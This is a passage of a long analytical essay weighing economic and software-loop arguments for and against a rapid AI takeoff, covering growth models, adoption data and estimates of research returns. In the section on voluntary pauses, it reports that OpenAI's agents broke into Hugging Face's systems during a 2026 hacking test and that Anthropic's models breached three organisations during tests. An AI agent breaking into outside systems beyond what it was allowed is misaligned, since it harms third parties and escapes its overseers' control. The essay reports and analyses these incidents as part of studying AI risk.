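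Daron Acemoglu, another Nobel laureate, estimated AI's effect on productivity over a decade in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He assumed that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the economy and that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of that work in that time. Early experiments suggested that AI saved about 27% of labour costs on such tasks. Multiplying these figures and adjusting for labour's share of total costs gives a productivity rise of about 0.7% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

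The method multiplies three inputs, so small disagreements about each can change the answer a lot. Doubling all three would raise it eightfold. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices in 2024 and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, as Jones and Tonetti report. Acemoglu's figure also leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of science, so it can't rule out the feedback needed for an explosion. It is best read as an estimate of the effect of 2023's AI spreading through firms at an ordinary speed.

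Other groups share economists' moderate expectations. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with good records and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and American economic growth of 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in official and private forecasts.

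### The case for growth above 30% a year

Tom Davidson made the opposite case in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He calls growth explosive when world output rises by more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. For most of history growth sped up because more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback stopped around 1900, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI could restart it because an economy can use its income to add AI workers, which it can't do with people. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

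Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, both then at Epoch AI, develop this into three arguments. The first adds two effects. Let β be the percentage by which output rises when machines, buildings and AI workers together increase by 1% and technology stays the same. An exact copy of the economy should produce as much as the original, which suggests a β of 1. Let r be the returns to research, which one study puts at 0.32 for the productivity of the whole American economy. Growth becomes faster than exponential if

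β + r > 1

Since r is 0.32, growth accelerates as long as β exceeds 0.68. Scarce land or energy could therefore reduce the return on additional machines and AI workers by almost a third without stopping the acceleration. This is a strong reply to the objection that ideas get harder to find, because r already accounts for that.

Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument assumes no new technology. They take 10¹⁵ calculations a second as the best guess for what a human brain does. At 2023 prices, the hardware and electricity for an AI worker of that size would cost about $15,000. If such a worker were as productive as the average American, an economy that invested 20% of its income could add workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year. Many countries already save 20% of their income. But if a brain does 10¹⁶ calculations a second, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything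 it earns. Cheaper chips would lower the cost, but the calculation leaves out the price of robots.

The third argument uses the weak-links formula itself. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating 90% of tasks multiplies output by 100 if workers move to the remaining tasks. Output would then grow by more than 30% a year if the increase were spread evenly over 17 years, even though people still do a tenth of the tasks, but by less than 10% a year if it were spread over 50. The result also assumes practically unlimited AI labour. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computers could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

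They judge how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth once AI can replace most human labour. On their scale, "unlikely" means 10–33% and "very unlikely" means 1–10%.

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth | Their main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% | Restrictions would have to last for decades worldwide. England banned exports of machinery during the Industrial Revolution, and smugglers defeated the ban. |
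| Land, energy or capital runs short | 10–33% | Energy use could grow about a thousandfold, and built-up land more than sixtyfold. |
| Automation takes many decades | 10–33% | It should take 30–40 years at most, and the last tasks bring the largest gains. |
| AI is too unreliable or unsafe to work without people | 10–33% | To block the explosion, people would have to keep about a quarter of tasks, with an elasticity near one third. |
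| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Past GDP figures show little consistent bias. |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% | More AI workers could raise output without new ideas. |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | 1–10% | Even if they reserved a quarter of tasks for people, output could rise eightfold. |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% | None of them let an economy buy more labour. |
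| Physical limits | 1–10% | The limits are too far away to matter this century. |

If the nine objections were independent and each had the probability in the middle of its range, the chance that none of them succeeds would be about one in four. Erdil and Besiroglu give a higher estimate because the objections are linked. For example, AI that is very good at solving problems would help with several obstacles at once. If AI can do nearly all work, they think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, and they call any estimate below 20% unreasonably low.

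The ranges are judgments, and two of the replies seem hasty. Delays of 30–40 years would rule out a rapid takeoff even if growth eventually exploded. The reply about human oversight assumes that an elasticity of one third is unusually low, yet Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value. The reply to the historical objection is better. Electricity made workers more productive without adding more of them, so its failure to change the growth rate is weak evidence about a machine that can replace a worker entirely.

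### The premise in dispute

The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Jones and Tonetti get an explosion if machines take over every essential task, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that there could be no explosion if enough work still requires people. They differ on whether AI and robots will, within a few decades, do practically every task the economy needs for less than a person's pay. Erdil and Besiroglu assume this and ask what follows, while Jones and Tonetti try to forecast it from the speed of past automation. An even chance of explosive growth after near-complete automation is therefore compatible with 2.5% growth in 2075, if automation takes that long.

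Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) likewise attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies to Jones that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040, because automation will come earlier than he is willing to consider.

Past automation is a poor guide if one general system can learn most jobs, because each earlier machine had to be designed for a particular task. The length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every few months, which is far outside the range of Jones and Tonetti's data. But software is only one link, and Jones and Tonetti name others that people seem likely to keep doing for decades, such as rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class, or helping a confused patient through the night. Jones's example of a link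 that is slow to automate is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than twenty years after the American military's 2005 race for driverless vehicles. The economists' case is therefore strongest against forecasts of explosive growth in the next ten years, which would require almost all physical work to be automated in that time.

The argument is much weaker as a case against rapid progress in AI itself, which could continue while output grew by 2.5% a year. Jones warns that weak links delay the benefits of powerful AI but may bring the dangers forward, because breaking one link can break the chain. For example, someone could use AI to hack the financial system even if it could not rewire a house.

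## The argument from slow adoption and political resistance

The weak links that economists describe are tasks that AI cannot do. Other sceptics argue that the tasks it can do will also change slowly, because people and organisations need time to learn to use a new technology and because laws or voters may hinder its use. On this view, even very capable AI would take decades to transform the world.

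Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they expect large changes from AI. But they think these changes will come gradually, however fast AI itself improves.

### From invention to everyday use

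Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's path into stages, each with its own speed limits. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, use software as an example.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Cost, hardware, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Product development | A code editor with built-in AI | Unreliable models, and knowledge that organisations have never written down |
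| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | The time people need to change their habits and learn the risks |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | The need to change firms, laws and social norms |

Businesses took longest to adapt to electricity. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little measurable effect on productivity. Productivity rose when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines, which also required them to change how they hired, trained and managed workers.

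Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individual people will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, partly because more complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

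The need for safety also limits how fast developers can learn from experience. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed a few hours to surpass every human player. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but the process has taken over two decades because each round of testing on real roads has to be safe.

Regulators enforce some of these limits, and governments can relax them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the European Union's AI Act, which puts strict requirements on high-risk systems. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed those requirements to December 2027 and August 2028.

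Past adoption was also less uniformly slow than the example of electricity suggests. On Noahpinion, Noah Smith cites research on electrification and computer-controlled machines which found that once a technology was worth adopting, productivity rose quickly in the places that adopted it and soon stopped rising. Forty years of slow national growth can therefore consist of many fast local changes at different times. If one general AI system became useful to many industries at once, more of those changes would happen together.

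### How the authors have revised their view

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (September 2025) restated their thesis that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when researchers develop it, so society has many chances to shape the outcome. They said this would hold even if AI improved itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system. For example, improving an AI's design does not shorten a clinical trial or reform an air traffic control agency.

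Narayanan and Kapoor also admitted that they were wrong to dismiss the feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast as a cognitive bias. They now think it has a real cause. AI companies can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight, whereas early internet users had to wait until they could afford a computer and a connection. Everyone then has to keep deciding whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor still insist that having access to AI is not the same as using it. In a 2024 survey, for example, most American doctors said they used AI, but often for mundane work such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

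Their view of self-improvement has changed more. In 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said that companies could achieve it in the lab. He added that the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the historical pattern. Two months later he wrote that AI might soon overcome its present lack of creativity and judgment in research. He expects people to remain a bottleneck even then, because they will do the work that falls between tasks and that nobody can specify well enough to hand over to AI.

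If the framework holds only until AI starts improving itself, it cannot show that a takeoff won't happen. Narayanan argues separately that self-improvement, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence are different things, and that none guarantees any of the others. Besides slow clinical trials, he cites the limits that chaos theory places on prediction, which rule out precise weather forecasts a year ahead. He thinks people are already close to such limits in a surprising number of tasks. AI research is not an obvious example, though, since models have improved steadily for years.

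### Adoption in 2026

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have recently used AI in any part of their business. The share answering yes rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI by the spring of 2031, which is slow compared with progress in AI but much faster than the spread of electricity. The survey counts all firms that use AI equally, whether a shop that tries a chatbot once or a bank that runs thousands of agents.

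The consulting firm McKinsey surveys managers about their companies. In *The state of AI in 2026*, it reported that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on profit was flat at 37%, which suggests that wider use has yet to pay off for most companies. But the question does not distinguish small effects from large ones, so profits from AI could be growing at the companies that already had some.

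The clearest evidence of a bottleneck comes from software. In a study MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared the amount of code developers produced with the amount of finished software they released. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

Narayanan's description of software work predicts a gap of about this size. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job. Engineers spent the rest of their time deciding what to build, and then testing, integrating and maintaining it. An increase of 180% means 2.8 times as much. If AI makes a third of the work 2.8 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, a project takes

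2/3 + (1/3)/2.8 ≈ 0.79

of its former time, so the same engineers finish 27% more projects. Even instant coding would raise the total by only 50%. The match with the measured 30% is partly luck, because 180% is the top of a range and more code does not always mean faster work. But it shows that a large gain in coding and a small gain in finished software are compatible, and that the second figure cannot rise much until AI takes over more of the surrounding work.

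Companies are slow to adopt AI agents partly because the agents are unreliable. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading AI companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here covers whether an agent succeeds consistently, copes with small changes, recognises its own failures and avoids irreversible damage. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks is useful if it always succeeds at the same ones, but much less useful if any task may fail without warning.

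Consumers have adopted AI faster than firms. In an August 2024 survey, less than two years after ChatGPT came out, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and that most people used AI rarely. In the survey, AI use took up 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points.

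AI companies' revenue is better evidence of rapid adoption, because many customers pay more when they use AI more. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. Citing unnamed sources, Axios reported in September 2026 that it was near $70 billion, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion. If these reports are right, the two companies' combined annualised revenue equals about 0.1% of world output. The growth is extraordinary for an industry, but the total is small enough to be consistent with the Census figures, since heavy users can multiply their spending while most firms buy nothing.

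### Political resistance and voluntary pauses

Most regulation affects how people use AI, but opposition to data centres could also slow its development. In August 2026 Texas paused grid connections for data centres, and campaigners elsewhere have sought local and state moratoria on building them. A pause on connections affects only sites not yet on the grid. Companies can also train models far from their customers, so a ban in one county mostly moves the work elsewhere. Texas matters more because it is one of the largest markets for new data centres. Such measures would have to spread widely or last for years to slow AI as a whole, and the software loop would still run on existing chips.

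AI companies have also slowed down by choice. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models and shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

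These pauses show that a leading company can stop valuable work under intense competition, at least when its own systems have caused alarm, but not that it can stop for long. METR has measured task lengths doubling every three to four months. At that rate, even a company that halted completely for two weeks would miss only about an eighth of a doubling. Some observers also doubt how much the companies gave up. In *Is an AI Bubble Bursting?*, a podcast episode from the autumn of 2026, Robert Wright and Liron Shapira discussed whether OpenAI's pause was merely public relations.

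A longer slowdown would need coordination. Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) reports that leaders and researchers at several AI companies spent weeks in the autumn issuing public warnings, and that some called for a joint slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): outside evaluators working inside AI companies, agreement within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first and OpenAI promised to match it, but this is the easiest step and does not slow progress by itself. *6/4* (mtslive, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also spoken in favour of slowing down if companies could do it effectively.

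Smith doubts that pacing would achieve much if an intelligence explosion is possible at all. Halving the rate of progress doubles the remaining time, so an explosion due in 2028 would come in about 2030, and one due in 2032 would come in about 2037. He thinks frightened governments could slow progress but not stop it completely. A five-year delay would still matter to anyone forecasting a date, since it is as large as many of the disagreements over technical limits.

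Narayanan wants regulators to concentrate on fully autonomous self-improvement, which he considers an easier and more important target than superintelligence or the amount of compute a company uses. He accepts AI doing many separate research tasks, as long as people can still oversee the whole process. In a post he quotes, OpenAI agrees that companies should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until they can do it safely. Such a rule would deliberately keep people in the research process even after AI could do without them.

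### Why AI companies may not have to wait

The main reply to the argument from slow adoption is that an AI company can use a new model in its own research before anyone else has access to it. To do this, it doesn't need customers, approval from a medical regulator or agreement from thousands of other firms. Its staff understand the technology, and most of the work already takes place on computers. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to depend on repeated exchanges between research and practical use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies this as a basic difference between the scenario and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay.

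Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how quickly internal adoption can happen. From 2023 to 2025, staff copied short pieces of code from chatbots into their own files. Coding agents then began to write and edit whole files, and by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software. The figure comes from Anthropic itself and measures code rather than research progress, so Demirer, Musolff and Yang's warning applies too. The example still shows that a firm can reorganise its work in two or three years when it has the skills and a strong incentive.

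Internal use also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise from deployment rather than development. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them internally, and slow adoption by customers did not protect Hugging Face.

Rivalry gives companies and governments a reason to shorten every delay they control. Vinge argued in 1993 that automation offers such large economic and military advantages that a ban would merely ensure that someone else got there first. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) add that the belief that AI will transform society can reinforce itself, since people who hold it feel pressure to build AI before their rivals do. The blogger oliviahelens makes a similar argument about safety policy in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, contending that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their means of attack.

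Narayanan and Kapoor answer that reckless companies often lose. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and now leads in safety, while Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. They also note that regulation ended similar races in industries from steamboats to meatpacking by making companies pay for the harm they caused. The comparison works better for products used in public than for research inside a company, where outsiders may not notice carelessness until something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

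Williams divides the rapid-takeoff view into separate claims about self-improvement, superintelligence and the transformation of the world. Slow adoption is a strong objection to the claim about transformation. Hospitals, courts and factories cannot reorganise as quickly as software can be updated. Even oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but she objects that a gradual start does not make AI comparable to earlier technologies, because the later effects could still be far larger.

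Slow adoption does little to weaken the claim about self-improvement, because a few companies could automate their research while most firms barely used AI. Weak sales could still slow those companies by leaving them less money for chips. The argument partly applies to the claim about superintelligence. An AI system can practise mathematics and programming inside a data centre, where computers check its answers. To become equally good at medicine or management, it may need years of experience in hospitals and firms, and it can get that experience only as fast as they adopt it.

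## The argument that software can improve on fixed hardware

In the software loop, AI would improve its own algorithms on existing chips, so the loop does not depend on power stations, factories or customers' habits, all of which change slowly. The case for a rapid takeoff within a few years rests mainly on this loop.

### From one generation to the next

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the loop in steps:

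1. A company trains a model that can do every task in AI research as well as its human researchers can.
2. Training takes far more compute than running the finished model, so the same chips can then run a great many copies. By their estimate, the chips that trained a leading model in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and within a few years the figure would be many millions.
3. The copies take over the search for better software.
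4. These improvements let the same chips run more copies, or more capable ones, and a larger workforce resumes the search.

The effective workforce may at first be smaller than the number of copies. If the first such models have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Better algorithms would reduce that time. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software has recently doubled in efficiency about every six months, and they guess that full automation would cut the doubling time to a month or two.

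### The condition for acceleration

Software progress speeds up if the AI workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and progress slows down. If it takes three papers, they need six weeks, and progress speeds up. If it takes four papers, twice as many as before, the pace stays the same.

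Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives the general condition from a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ · E^λ · A^(−β)

A is the efficiency of the software, E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the same effort produces growth that is 2^β times slower. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work.

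When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips c, effort is proportional to efficiency, so E = cA. Substituting this gives

growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent on A is positive and growth speeds up as the software improves. If the two are equal, growth is steady, and if λ is smaller, growth slows. The returns to research, r, are the ratio λ/β, so growth accelerates when r is above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before.

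Outside the loop, r is simply the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so researchers can estimate it from past data.

The table shows four rounds at two values of r, with λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes 30 days. Work is given relative to the first round.

| Round | AI researchers | Work needed, r = 0.7 | Days, r = 0.7 | Work needed, r = 1.3 | Days, r = 1.3 |
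|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.7 | 40 | 1.7 | 26 |
| 3 | 4 | 7.2 | 54 | 2.9 | 22 |
| 4 | 8 | 19.5 | 73 | 5.0 | 19 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. At r = 1.3 the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, and the formula reaches infinity after about 203 days. However, r would fall before then as the software neared its limits.

Software progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. At r = 0.7, software would become 32 times as efficient in under ten months, which Eth and Davidson compare with the recent yearly gain from software and hardware together. The 32-fold gain would come once AI could do the work of its own developers.

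### Estimates of r

Historical estimates of r, most of them from Epoch AI, compare how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Eth and Davidson add a rough estimate for algorithms in general. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimate for language models.

| Field | Central estimate | Range | Main problem with the data |
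|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | They cover one program, Stockfish |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Includes 1 | One average rate of improvement |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | One average rate, for training rather than running models |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | Includes 1 | One average rate, for the amount of data needed rather than compute |
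| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Average rates, from a period when compute also grew quickly |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | Includes 1 | One average rate of improvement |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | None given | Jobs and degrees in computing stand in for research effort |

The only central estimate below 1 is for chess, the field with the best data. Stockfish's developers measure the gain from each update and record how many tests they run, so Epoch AI could track effort and results over time. For most of the other fields, it had a single average growth rate and a count of people who had published relevant papers. It therefore gives chess the most weight and concludes that the data don't strongly support a singularity from software alone. But chess programs are not much like language models, and the chess estimate is only slightly more than one standard error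 below 1.

Hardware also improved steadily in all these fields, so the estimates may credit researchers with some progress that came from better hardware. Ho and Whitfill calculate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that counting compute as a research input cuts the returns to labour about threefold, to below 1.

Eth and Davidson put r at about 1 to 4 today, because the estimates mostly measure efficiency and leave out new abilities. They lower this to 0.5 to 2 for a world where compute has stopped growing. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden arrive at a median of 1.2 in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from the computer-vision estimate of 1.4 and adjust it five times:

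- They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training can also produce a more capable model. They judge that doubling training efficiency is as useful as having four times as many copies.
- They raise it to 4 for improvements made after training, such as better prompts and tools.
- They lower it to 3 because the compute for experiments would no longer grow.
- They lower it to 1.7 because larger machines have repeatedly opened up new sets of easy ideas, and fixed hardware would not.
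- They lower it to 1.2 because researchers will have used up more of the easy ideas by 2030.

The adjustments nearly cancel out, but any of them could be wrong by enough to change the conclusion. The first adjustment is based on small machine-learning experiments and on studies of how much productivity varies between people. Without it, the same calculation gives about 0.6, which means progress would fade.

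Since r should fall as software improves, Eth and Davidson argue that an explosion is more likely the sooner AI can automate its own research. They also see no reason why the limit should lie just above human ability. Both points suggest that r could stay above 1 for a while, though neither shows that it is above 1 now.

### How much progress in a year

Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. In their scenario, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability that think 30 times as fast. Compute stays constant, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe.

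The company would then have 900 times as much research labour, but progress would not be 900 times as fast, because researchers working in parallel duplicate effort and experiments still need chips. In Davidson and Houlden's simple model, faster thinking multiplies the pace by 30^0.5, or about 5.5, and having more researchers multiplies it by 30^0.3, or about 2.8. Together they make software progress about 15 times as fast. Surveys of AI researchers pointed to speed-ups of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

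They let r start anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6 and set the ceiling on software 6 to 16 factors of ten above the starting point. In each simulation, r falls steadily as the software improves and reaches zero at the ceiling. With the median values, r drops below 1 after about two of the eleven factors of ten to the ceiling, so progress speeds up for a while and then slows.

They measure the results in years of AI progress at the recent pace, counting both chips and software. GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, and ChatGPT are three such years apart. Because they credit software with half of recent progress, achieving three years of total progress in one year through software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

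| Amount of progress | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| More than 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

The one-year results depend largely on the assumed starting speed. Davidson and Houlden assume that a starting speed-up of 2 to 4 times is as likely as one of 4 to 8 times or 8 to 16 times. This gives a 60% chance that software progress starts at more than six times its recent pace, and a 17% chance of more than twenty times. If the pace then never changed, the chances of getting more than three and more than ten years of progress in one year would also be 60% and 17%. These figures nearly match the simulated results because, over a year, the simulations that speed up roughly offset those that slow down.

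The feedback loop matters more over shorter periods. Ten years of progress in four months requires software to progress at sixty times its recent pace, while the fastest simulations start at 32 times that pace. About a tenth of the simulations still achieve it, so software progress in those runs must have accelerated greatly after the start.

A sceptic of an explosion therefore still has to explain why a huge automated workforce would not cause a large one-time jump. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and consider the ceiling especially uncertain. Part of their estimate applies a rule for training language models to the brain, which suggests that the brain has far too many connections for the amount it learns in a lifetime. James Tillman, also at Forethought, doubts this part in its podcast episode with Davidson, *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion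 in a Data Centre* (2026). By that rule, an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years.

### The months it takes to train a model

If training a leading model always took three months, as it does now, researchers could train at most four successive generations a year, however fast they worked.

Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that a company can use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, the company could finish the next run in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute.

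He estimates that software would have to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubled. Halving the training time would take a sixth doubling, so the acceleration would take about 20% longer. When he and Houlden added retraining to their simulations, none of the probabilities changed by more than about two percentage points.

Retraining causes a longer delay if automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. In one of Davidson's examples, an explosion that would take 5 months without retraining takes 16 months if the first run lasts 100 days, and 10 months if it lasts 30 days. He concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless companies shorten their training runs beforehand or find large improvements that need no retraining, such as better tools. His estimates assume that a single training run can be spread across more chips,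 and he accepts that retraining could cause a much longer delay if it can't. The need to retrain is a strong objection to a takeoff lasting weeks but a weak objection to one lasting a year or two. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* similarly argues that a shortage of training data would slow the loop without stopping it.

### Cheaper AI researchers and more capable ones

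Using a single value of r assumes that many weak researchers can substitute for one strong researcher. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible. He argues that no number of first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

His model therefore divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of work that a given number of chips can do on those tasks. Because every task is necessary to some degree, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough:

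- If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do become weak links, as in the economists' models. With Tadepalli's preferred elasticity of substitution of 0.61, AI that could do 90% of tasks would multiply research output by at most about 370.
- If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing. Chips that supply as much labour as the human staff can at most double research output, even when AI can do everything.

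Tadepalli derives separate measures of returns for progress in capability and progress in efficiency, and both have to exceed 1 for growth to accelerate. If a single r covered both, very fast progress in capability could make up for slow progress in efficiency.

He estimates the returns to efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. This estimate is the ratio of two growth rates on a logarithmic scale. AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold.

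Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so he measures capability indirectly through METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He estimates from how long people took to complete 96 of METR's tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46% of the growth in the horizon to software and the rest to compute. The result is a return of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

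Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. The returns to efficiency exceeded 1 in 56% of the draws, the returns to capability did in 85%, and both did in 49%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence and the data are too poor to support a precise forecast. He is more confident that efficiency is the main obstacle, since its returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. Faster growth in the time horizon would therefore make an explosion only slightly more likely in his model.

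The four estimates of efficiency progress that Tadepalli combines range from about 9% a year to 3.2-fold a year. The highest is based on the falling price of running models that anyone can download. The lowest counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, which account for a factor of 2.6 out of a nearly 7,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Using the highest estimate alone would give returns of about 1.4, and the lowest alone would give 0.1.

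The lowest estimate matters because a software explosion would have to happen without larger machines. It may be too pessimistic, since researchers could still find new algorithms suited to the scale they already have, but the average of 1.07 doesn't show how much depends on whether they can.

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could make an explosion harder, and AI with better research judgment than any person, which could make one easier. He counts such judgment as a gain in efficiency, but his data would miss much of it because they track the falling cost of reaching a fixed score. Better data on efficiency would reduce the uncertainty more than better data on everything else in the model combined. Tillman and Davidson point out that AI companies hold the data that could settle such questions, and they discuss the case for making the data public.

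## Whether AI research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it

Estimates of the returns to software research from historical data fall both above and below 1, so they don't settle whether progress would speed up on fixed hardware. In 2026 researchers began to estimate the feedback more directly, using AI companies' figures on how much their models help with research. The sceptics' general argument is older and draws on the history of other sciences.

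### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that scientific progress slows as understanding deepens, because each new level takes more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They called this the complexity brake. They thought faster computers would not overcome it, because human-level AI would require a detailed scientific understanding of the mind.

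Companies have since built capable AI without that understanding, by training large networks on data. But the brake may still apply to the search for better training methods.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion requires accelerating growth in intelligence over many generations of machines, and that I. J. Good and his successors have not justified such a strong claim. He expects good ideas to become harder to find and slow stages of research to hold up the rest. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance.

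A post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's centre for information technology policy, models diminishing returns by assuming that intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. After a time T, intelligence would reach only about T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth. The writer finds it very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns like those in chess. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* compares AI with evolution. A fitter species has a larger population and so more chances of a useful mutation, and evolution also improves its own mechanisms, yet no biological singularity has followed.

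These examples show that a feedback loop doesn't have to lead to explosive growth, but they don't show how strong the loop in AI research is. The logarithm, for instance, is an assumption.

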